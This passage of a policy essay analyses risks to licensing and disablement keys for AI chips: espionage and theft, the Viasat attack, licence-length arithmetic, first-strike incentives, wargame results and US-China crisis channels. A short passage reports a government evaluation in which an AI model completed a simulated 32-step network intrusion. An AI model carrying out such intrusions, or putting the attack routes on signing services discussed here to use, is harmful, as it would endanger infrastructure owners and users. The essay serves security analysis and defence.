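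Modern security modules would have made Walker's job harder, since a custodian can't photograph a key that never leaves its device. An intelligence service would instead look for someone who maintains the modules, writes the software that decides what to sign, or builds the hardware. It could also threaten a custodian's family. Rules that require several custodians to sign protect against a single traitor, but custodians who work together for years get to know each other, and one could recruit another, as Walker recruited a friend he had met in the Navy.

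The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's board is investigating the alleged Chinese approach to its chief executive, which Beijing denies. Its account doesn't connect the allegation with signing keys.

#### Attacks by AI

Even a large intelligence service has to choose its targets because skilled hackers are scarce, but AI is weakening that limit. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute had tested whether Anthropic's model could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

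The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded signing centre. It is stronger evidence about attacks on the suppliers, contractors and employees connected with the key. A service that could run thousands of competent intrusions at once could try them all, and might need only one to have been careless. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they can't patch a flaw in circuits already built into millions of chips.

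#### Theft and denial

Lindsay warns that it is extremely difficult to gain remote access to nuclear command or control it covertly. Hackers must tailor almost every operation to its target and gather a great deal of intelligence beforehand, and he thinks defenders start to gain the advantage when the target is complex and valuable. Secretly copying a well-protected governance key would probably be hard for the same reasons. Five custodians with separate hardware and an offline key might prevent this for many years, although Microsoft's experience suggests that they might not know if they had failed.

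Disabling the licensing system would be easier than stealing the key, because the attackers would not need to extract a secret or remain unnoticed after they strike. RAND's levels measure resistance to theft, so a system could reach SL5 and still be easy to disable. Access to administrators' accounts, of the kind Volt Typhoon held in some companies for years, might be enough to wipe the servers that prepare licences or corrupt the records of which chips qualify. Destroying every backup of the key would be much harder, but it would be unnecessary if the attacker needed to stop the chips for only a few weeks. If the licensing key is always online, a top intelligence service would have a good chance of causing an interruption that long, and its government would have reason to prepare one well before any war.

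## What an attack on the key would achieve in a war

If an attacker stopped the signing of licences for three weeks, the share of licensed chips that halted might be less than a quarter or as high as 100%. It would depend mainly on how long each licence lasts.

### How fast the chips would stop

Suppose that every licence lasts T days and that owners renew at evenly spread times. When signing stops, some chips have a full licence, some are about to run out, and the rest are in between. The share still running t days later is

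1 − t/T

until day T, when the last chip stops. The same T determines how quickly a regulator can stop a dangerous user by refusing renewal. On average that user has half a licence left, so the regulator has to wait T/2 days.

| Licence length | Chips running after 2 days | After 7 days | After 21 days | Average delay in stopping a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6 hours |
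| 7 days | 71% | 0% | 0% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 93% | 77% | 30% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 98% | 92% | 77% | 45 days |

Changing the renewal schedule doesn't remove the trade-off. If owners topped up a seven-day allowance every day, all their chips would run for six days after an attack and then stop within a day. But the regulator would need six and a half days, on average, to stop anyone. The average reserve always equals the average delay, because both are the time left on a licence. A regulator could give hospitals and the armed forces longer licences than research laboratories. That would protect the services that matter most in a war, but the regulator would be slow to stop a trusted user who did something dangerous.

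The formula also assumes that all the security blocks on a chip renew together. In Petrie's design, a single halted block spoils the whole computation. If 1,000 blocks renewed their seven-day licences at random times, the first licence would expire, on average, about ten minutes after signing stopped. Owners would therefore need to synchronise the blocks carefully to get the resilience shown in the table.

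They could also ration what they had. The blocks count operations rather than days, so an idle chip uses little of its allowance. With seven-day licences, the average chip would have three and a half days of full-speed work left when signing stopped. A government that needed only a tenth of the country's AI computing power could make this last 35 days, if it could take control of private data centres, move work from chip to chip, and keep the idle chips switched on throughout.

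### When the power fails too

Because Petrie's chips restart with no allowance, a long licence protects them only while the power stays on. Let q be the share of chips that have lost power since signing stopped. If the power cuts hit chips regardless of how much allowance they had left, the share still running is

(1 − q) × (1 − t/T)

With 90-day licences, 98% of chips would still be running two days after an attack on the signing service. If half the chips had also lost power, 49% would be running.

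If the key were unavailable, a power outage would only need to outlast a data centre's batteries and generators, whereas idling an ordinary data centre for a month means keeping the power off for the whole month. A state that already had hidden access to power companies, as Volt Typhoon did, could try to time an outage to coincide with the attack on the key.

A blackout would strain even a working signing service. Restarting the million chips in Petrie's example takes a billion signatures, which a service built for the average load would need 12 hours to produce. Designers could reduce the danger by keeping the allowance in memory that survives a restart, though they would then have to protect that memory from tampering. Petrie's earlier firmware design is less vulnerable to blackouts, because a restarted chip could presumably load a stored licence.

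A stolen disablement key would let the thief choose which chips to stop. Each chip that received the order would stop at once, regardless of the length of its licence. But owners who saw the first data centres fail could disconnect the others, so the thief would want to send every order within minutes.

### The Viasat attack

Russia carried out roughly this kind of attack on 24 February 2022, the day it invaded Ukraine. It targeted KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network that the American company Viasat had bought the year before. Ukrainian military and police units were among the network's customers, according to contracts that Reuters examined (*Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, Gulf Today, 2022).

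At about 6 p.m. on 23 February, somebody began trying to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that administrators used to reach KA-SAT's control servers in northern Italy. The first attempts failed, but CyberScoop reports that the intruders found a working credential some hours later. Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN device in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), and both accounts may be right.

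The intruders then moved through the management network to the part that controls customers' modems. At 03:02 UTC (05:02 in Kyiv), modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Staff forced the hostile modems offline, but more appeared over the next several hours. Meanwhile, the intruders sent management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over 45 minutes. CyberScoop puts the total at 40,000 to 45,000. A few hours earlier, Russian hackers had attacked Ukrainian government computers with a data-erasing program, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022).

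Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its firmware or its normal update process. One of its officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hackers had used "the normal function of the management plane", which is the system operators use to control the modems. CyberScoop reported that Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, judged the attack much less sophisticated than people had expected and thought it had needed less preparation. This should worry the builders of a disablement system, since an intruder might likewise get its operators' computers to send genuine shutdown orders.

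Viasat fully stabilized the network within several days. Repairing the modems took much longer, because many could no longer go online to receive an update and needed a factory reset. By 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements and was still supplying more.

Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to The Record, although US and EU officials believed it was meant to hamper the Ukrainian government and military. Destroying a licensing key could spread the damage even more widely if many countries' chips relied on the same one.

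Accounts of the Viasat attack's military effect conflict. Euronews (2022) quoted Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, as telling reporters on 15 March that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and lists a loss of military communications among its effects. But that September Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that reporters had misunderstood him, and that Ukraine had lost a backup service while its main links kept working (Zero Day, *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*). EuRepoC (2023), a European project that catalogues cyberattacks, also considers the effect on the army and police limited.

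Zhora's later account is more convincing because it is more specific, though an official whose country is at war has reasons to play down damage. If he is right, the hackers achieved their technical goal but gained little from it, because the Ukrainians had another way to communicate. An army that could work without AI for a few weeks, or that kept some chips without the lock, would be similarly hard to hurt through a governance key.

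Recovery could be easier or harder than it was for Viasat. An authority that still had its key could revive halted chips by sending new licences, without anyone touching the hardware. If every copy of a wired-in key were gone, owners would need new chips, which are far scarcer than modems.

### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying the same research.

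Estimates of ownership give China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies own over 70% of the world's total, while Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total, so including it raises China's share to roughly 8%, close to the estimate based on where chips ended up.

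China increasingly relies on its own chips. By April 2026 Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, had overtaken Nvidia as its main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated performance. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. One data centre in Inner Mongolia runs on Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Todd Tiahrt, a former US congressman who opposes the Chip Security Act, wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, though he named no source.

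These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the gap should persist because Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

But a key built into American chips wouldn't affect Huawei's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of China's AI computing power comes from Chinese chips, that the rest of the world uses only US-designed ones, and that every chip within a system's scope has the lock. If the licensing key were lost, these shares of the world's AI computing power would stop:

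| Chips that need the key | In the United States | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US-designed chips | 72% | 5% | 18% |
| Only exported US-designed chips | 0% | 5% | 18% |
| All AI chips, including Chinese ones | 72% | 10% | 18% |

In the first case, the United States would lose almost all its computing power, while China would keep 5% of the original world total. China, which started with about a seventh of America's computing power, would then have nearly all of what was still running. If only a quarter of China's computing power came from Chinese chips, it would keep 2.5% and still be far ahead of the United States.

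If only exported chips had the lock, an attack would spare the United States and most of the risk would fall on its allies and other customers. They would have good reason to ask why American data centres were exempt. Some Chinese companies would suffer too, because they rent computing power abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

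Chips made before the lock became compulsory would keep running after an attack, so exposure would grow gradually as locked chips were added. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would provide a quarter of that computing power after 20 months and about 6% after 40. A government that wanted a wartime reserve of unlocked chips would have to keep old ones on purpose or exempt some new ones.

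### What the armed forces run on them

In a war, the share of chips a country loses matters less than what its forces were using them for. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two major Pentagon programmes run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. One is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, through which the Pentagon obtains cloud computing. The other is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Kahn also cites several news organisations' reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during its 2026 strikes on Iran. Claude runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

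That shows the military uses AI, but not that it depends on it. Much cloud computing runs on ordinary processors, which a key for AI chips wouldn't affect, so the military's messages, maps and supply records might remain available if licensing failed. Analysts who lost an AI model could go back to slower methods if they still knew how. The Pentagon has little reason to publish details of its fallback plans, and China's military is no more open about its own. Schneider's premise that a military has no adequate fallback therefore remains unproven for AI.

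Halting a training run would make little difference in a three-week war, but disabling a model that was already choosing targets could affect the fighting on the first day. Running such a model for military users probably takes a small part of a country's AI computing power, so rationing might keep it running long after most civilian services had stopped. An attacker who wanted to cripple the armed forces would need to deny them that small part too.

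### Drones, cables and power stations

Iran has already stopped data centres without using a key. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. The Uptime Institute, a data centre consultancy, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. According to Kahn, an Iranian news agency claimed that Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim, and it isn't known whether the strikes affected US military computing.

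A second part of AWS's Bahrain region failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS admitted it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Losing a licensing key would stop chips from working but would not cause fire or water damage to the data center.

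The strikes had a much narrower reach, however, and most customers moved their work to other regions. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts the local disruption with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world. A global licensing failure would resemble the software failures, because licences would run out in every region and customers would have nowhere to move their AI work.

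An attack on the key might stop the chips that run most of America's AI without missiles. To do the same with missiles, an enemy would have to hit many sites on the US mainland. The buildings are easy targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a data centre fully offline. AI data centres also tend to be far larger than the Gulf data centres that Iran hit, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. But the Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, while China would have to strike across the Pacific at the territory of a nuclear power.

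Cutting undersea cables could separate many users from distant data centres, but it would be a poor way to block AI chips' licences. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Licence renewal requests, however, are small enough for a courier to carry on a memory stick. Petrie estimates that sending the random numbers for a renewal takes about 10 kilobytes, apparently for each chip, so the requests from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte.

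An attack on the electricity grid could stop many data centres at once, along with water pumps, factories and home heating. Ordinary chips would stop only for as long as the outage lasted, and generators would shorten that time. After the Gulf strikes, the authorities cut power to the AWS sites because of fire. If the chips there had used Petrie's design, even the undamaged ones would have had to wait for new licences.

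A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of replacement chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Chips already installed would keep working if TSMC's factories were lost. But if an attacker had also destroyed every copy of a wired-in licensing key, American companies would need millions of new chips that TSMC couldn't deliver. China would also be short of chips, and Epoch AI rates it 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Still, SMIC, a manufacturer on the Chinese mainland, makes Huawei's newest AI processors, so China could keep adding a modest number of chips that no American key controlled.

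## Would the key give states a reason to strike first or escalate?

Losing a licensing key could leave the United States with almost no working AI chips while China kept some of its own. If leaders on either side expected such a loss in a war, the key might make war more likely. They might attack because they thought an attack was coming, or because they had secret access to the key and feared losing it. They might also find foreign spies in the signing system and mistake them for saboteurs. Strategists have long studied these dangers in nuclear command and control, and some apply to AI chips much more closely than others.

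### Fear of being struck first

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found nuclear deterrence theory, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two governments that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war. Each considers striking only because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same way. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first.

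A simple calculation shows how a governance key could reduce it. Let L1 be what a state loses in a war it starts, L2 what it loses in a war the other side starts, and p the chance that the other side will attack. Peace costs nothing. Waiting then costs p × L2 on average, while striking first costs L1 for certain, so a government that wants to minimise its losses strikes when

p > L1/L2

If L1 is 60 and L2 is 80, to take illustrative numbers, a government strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 75%. If both states depend on a vulnerable governance key, the victim of a surprise attack would also lose its AI, which raises L2 to 120 and lowers the threshold to 50%. Two governments that each put the chance of attack at 60% would then strike, when without the key they would have waited. Each also knows that the other's threshold has fallen, which gives it a reason to raise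 its estimate of the chance of attack.

This calculation assumes that striking first prevents the enemy's attack. That is reasonable if the enemy would need bombers to destroy the signing centres, since a first strike might destroy the bombers. It is much less reasonable if the enemy already has hidden access, because missiles cannot destroy every copy of a stolen key, and malware inside a signing centre can be set on a timer to run even after a first strike.

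In the example, the attack on the key accounts for 40 of the 120 units of loss. Let r be the chance that the enemy can still carry out that attack after being struck, and assume that it will if it can, since the two states are now at war. The expected loss from striking first is then 60 + 40r, and the threshold becomes (60 + 40r)/120.

| Chance that the enemy's access survives a first strike (r) | Strike if the chance of being attacked is above |
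|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 83% |

Once r passes 75%, the key makes a first strike less attractive than before the key existed, because the striker would bring on the attack it feared. The turning point is the old threshold, L1/L2, however much damage the attack on the key would do. A competent intelligence service would try to make its access survive a war, so r could well be high. Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox is therefore weaker here than it first appears. A government that fears for its key would do better to look for the intruder, or prepare to manage without the chips, than to start a war.

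Chips also differ from warheads because a country whose AI chips have stopped can still retaliate with its missiles and submarines, provided that nothing essential to nuclear command runs on the locked chips. Its leaders don't have to act at once to keep that ability. In the nuclear case, Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weak command and control puts a country's secure second-strike capability in doubt, meaning its ability to survive an enemy's first strike and respond with nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that superpowers could come to fear this weakness so much that they seriously considered striking first.

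Leaders would probably also have more time to decide than in a nuclear crisis, when a warning may leave a president only minutes. With seven-day licences, most chips would still be running two days after an attack on the signing service. But a stolen disablement key would remove that delay.

### Access that may not last

Hidden access creates another pressure to escalate, which Gartzke and Lindsay describe in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. Nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the weapons, whereas hidden access to the enemy's computers, like Canopy Wing, stops being useful once the enemy learns of it. The side with access therefore keeps it secret, and the two sides enter a crisis with different ideas of who is stronger.

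An invented example shows why this can lead to war. Two states dispute a territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 5 points by fighting. Their chances of winning would be even, but one secretly controls the other's signing service, which raises its chance to 70%. That state expects 65 points from war and won't settle for less. Its rival still believes the odds are even, so it expects 45 points from war and will concede at most 55, which leaves no settlement that both would accept. The stronger state could make a settlement possible by proving its advantage, but the rival would then repair the signing service and the advantage would disappear.

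Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have begun to formalise this kind of crisis. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* starts from the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer most if neither does. A state that has secretly weakened its opponent expects to survive if neither backs down. The opponent doesn't know it has been weakened, so it sees no new reason to back down.

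Secret access also loses value if its owner waits too long to use it. If defenders have a 0.1% chance of finding an intruder on any given day, the intruder has a 97% chance of going undetected for another month. If a crisis puts the defenders on alert and the daily chance rises to 5%, the intruder's chance of going undetected for a month falls to 21%. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state with such a fleeting advantage would want forces mobilised or deployed to exploit it "before the window closes". The rival would see the forces without knowing why they were there, and might mobilise too.

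The pressure on a state to act early depends on what its spies have obtained. If they control a signing server, they could lose that control with the next software update, whereas a copied key that is wired into the chips would still work after the update, so the state could wait.

The length of the licences also affects when an attacker would have to act. An attacker who wants every chip to have stopped when the fighting starts must halt the signing a week before if licences last seven days, or a month before if they last 30. Russia could disable Viasat's modems on the morning it invaded Ukraine, but an attack on a licensing service would come while diplomats were still talking, and would give the victim time to repair the service, mobilise or retaliate. Denying a licensing key is therefore a poor way to launch a surprise attack. An attacker who could also cut the power could wait longer,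 because Petrie's chips restart with no allowance, and one who had stolen a disablement key could wait until the last hour.

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

A war can also begin by mistake. Spying on a governance key could easily cause inadvertent escalation, which happens when a state does something it did not expect others to see as escalatory.

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, described the underlying problem in his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A state may break into a rival's networks defensively, to learn what the rival is planning. If the rival finds the intrusion, it can't be sure the motive is defensive and has to consider the worst case. It may respond with intrusions of its own, which look just as threatening to the first state.

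Every government whose chips depended on a governance key would have good defensive reasons to spy on it. China might want to know whether Washington planned to withhold licences, and the United States might want to know whether someone had secretly approved licences for smuggled chips. To find out, each would need access to the same servers a saboteur would need to wipe.

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has studied what happens when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which he calls "entanglement". He points out in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that an attack on shared command systems in a conventional war would also weaken the victim's control over its nuclear weapons, even if the attacker cared only about the conventional fighting.

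Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) describes two ways in which attacks on sensors and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim mistakes an attack on early-warning systems for the start of a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", a state hopes to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for instance by destroying some of the enemy's missiles before launch. If it is losing the sensors and communications it needs to do this, it may feel it has to act while it still can.

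Neither would apply to a key that governed only civilian research chips. But if the armed forces used locked chips to analyse satellite pictures, a halt in licensing could look like an attempt to blind them. If they used those chips to track the enemy's mobile missile launchers, the damage-limitation window would close as the licences ran out. Using separate, unlocked chips for early warning and nuclear command would remove the most dangerous form of entanglement. The attacker would have to be able to see that they were separate, because it needs to know which systems its operation will affect.

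Acton added three sources of error in a 2020 article, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. A state might mistake espionage for an attack, malware might spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or the victim might blame the wrong country. The last error is a particular risk with a governance key used around the world, because a third country that wanted to hurt both great powers could disable the signing service and leave them to accuse each other.

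Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject much of the theory of entanglement. They call its "use it or lose it" logic false and say that states have often used weapons suited to both conventional and nuclear missions without causing a nuclear war. Their objection to the logic is persuasive for AI chips, because a leader who launched nuclear weapons to avoid losing some computers would risk losing the country. Their historical evidence is weaker, because no nuclear power has crippled another great power's shared conventional and nuclear command systems in a war. An act far short of a nuclear launch, such as bombing the suspected hackers' headquarters, could also turn a misunderstanding into a war.

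### What players did in a wargame

No wargame about AI governance keys is publicly known. The closest experiment, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), concerns nuclear command. In it, 580 people played in 115 teams at institutions that included the US Naval War College, Harvard and Stanford, with other sessions in Norway, Thailand and Argentina and online. About 71% of the players were American. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

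Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The players discussed each scenario and wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played the opponent, and the second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first.

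The designers randomly assigned teams to one of four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had an "exploit", secret access that would very probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Those in the second learned from their intelligence service that the enemy had the same access to the team's own system, which the study calls a "vulnerability". The third group had both, and a control group had neither.

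| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Fear of being disarmed did not drive the players to nuclear first strikes. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, often because they doubted that the weapons would work. Confidence was more dangerous, since every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. The groups averaged about 29 teams, so the percentages in the table amount to roughly six teams with only the exploit and three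 with both the exploit and the vulnerability. The difference between six and three could easily be luck. But if the exploit had made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from the half of the teams that had one would be about 0.2%.

The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with conventional or other attacks, and only four planned an attack without it. Just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans.

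These results fit the closing window better than the fear of being struck first. Like hidden access to a signing service, the exploit was secret, powerful and likely to expire. Many players thought using it was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert and perhaps deniable, and they would probably think the same of an attack on AI chips. Some teams held back because they feared nuclear retaliation, which would presumably worry them less if the target were only a licensing service. States might therefore be quicker to use access to a governance key than access to nuclear command.

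An attack on a key is less likely to cause the escalation seen in the game. Teams grew bolder because they expected the exploit to stop the enemy from launching its missiles. Disabling the enemy's AI chips offers no such prospect, so it gives a state much less reason to attack the missiles themselves.

Teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as the exploit-only group in the milder crisis, but slightly more often in the severe one. This hints that under a mutual veto, knowing that the other side could do the same would restrain states in a milder crisis but not in a severe one.

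The study is limited because the players risked nothing real and because Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The two states were also equal, unlike the United States and China in AI chips. When asked how a stronger or weaker enemy would have changed their plans, at least 40% of respondents said they would have used more cyber operations in either case.

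Some teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or by making the launch automatic. Both measures keep a launch possible if the chain of command is broken, but they increase the risk of an accidental war. The operators of a licensing service might similarly let local officials issue emergency licences, or have chips renew their own licences in a crisis. The risk would be different, because chips that anyone can renew are dangerous only if somebody uses them for something the lock was meant to prevent.

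Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative connections, so that an attacker can't be sure of success. In a later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Dividing a governance key among several custodians would reduce the incentive for deliberate escalation, but each extra link would make a failure during a crisis harder to investigate.

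### How often cyber operations lead to war

The record so far is fairly reassuring. Schneider and colleagues summarise a growing body of case studies, experiments and wargames that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore also found little blowback when states used cyber capabilities openly. The attack on Viasat spilled over into Germany, a NATO member, which did not respond with force.

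Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, was not persuaded by Rovner's argument. One good reason to be careful with the record is that it consists mostly of espionage and limited disruption. States may have avoided escalation partly because they chose operations that their victims could tolerate. Stopping most of a great power's AI chips would do far more damage, and the victim might respond as it would to a similarly damaging physical attack.

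The most likely incident is that a government finds foreign spies in a licensing service during peacetime. Judging by past cases, it would probably respond with no more than expulsions and sanctions. Past cases are a weaker guide to what a government would do if its army used the chips and it found the spies on the eve of a war over Taiwan, because that situation has no close precedent.

### Promises not to attack

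Governments could try to reduce these dangers by agreeing not to attack each other's keys. Scholars have discussed a similar ban for nuclear command systems, but Schneider and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to reach. Their players included nuclear and cyber experts, and most teams with an exploit used it in the severe crisis. A government that kept such an agreement would also have no real way to check whether its rival did.

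A ban on attacking governance keys would have to say whether it covered spying. If it forbade only sabotage, an agency could remain inside the signing service for years without breaking the agreement, and its intentions would become clear only when it attacked. Violations would be much easier to judge under a ban on all intrusion, because any foreign malware in the service would count as one. But governments rarely give up spying on something they depend on, least of all when a rival could use it to stop their chips.

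The ban might still be easier to monitor than a similar ban covering nuclear command, because a nuclear power will not show its rivals how it sends launch orders. The custodians of a shared key could publish a list of the signing centres and let inspectors from several countries examine the logs. The inspectors might then find an intruder, but they would also learn a lot that would be useful to their own countries' intelligence services.

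### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China now have a limited agreement to warn each other about AI incidents. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and, in the White House's words, "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither statement mentions chips that need licences.

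On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government might mistake a technical event for an attack.

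Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Neither government is known to have announced any results.

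Even a working channel may lack information. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for overseeing AI. This would be less of a problem for a licensing authority, because it would know within minutes that its own service had stopped.

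Convincing the other side would be harder. If an American signing centre failed, Washington could use the channel to deny that it was withholding licences, but it would also deny this if it were withholding them. It could support its denial by having a backup centre issue licences at once or by letting Chinese engineers inspect the damage. Both would work better if the two governments had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

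Military officers would probably need to be part of that procedure. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and that a separate group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration had slowed the negotiations.

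## Coercion by the key's holder or its thief, and how other states respond

A government could use a governance key to win concessions without stopping any chips, because the threat to stop them may be enough. Both the lawful holder and a thief can make that threat, but a thief who proves the theft helps the victim undo it. Buyers complicate coercion for both, since those who suspect that the chips have a kill switch may go elsewhere, whether or not it exists.

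### The lawful holder's leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines this kind of leverage in finance and on the internet. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers usually gain most by connecting to the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Weaponized interdependence is the use of such a position to coerce other states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can turn its place in a network into a bargaining advantage.

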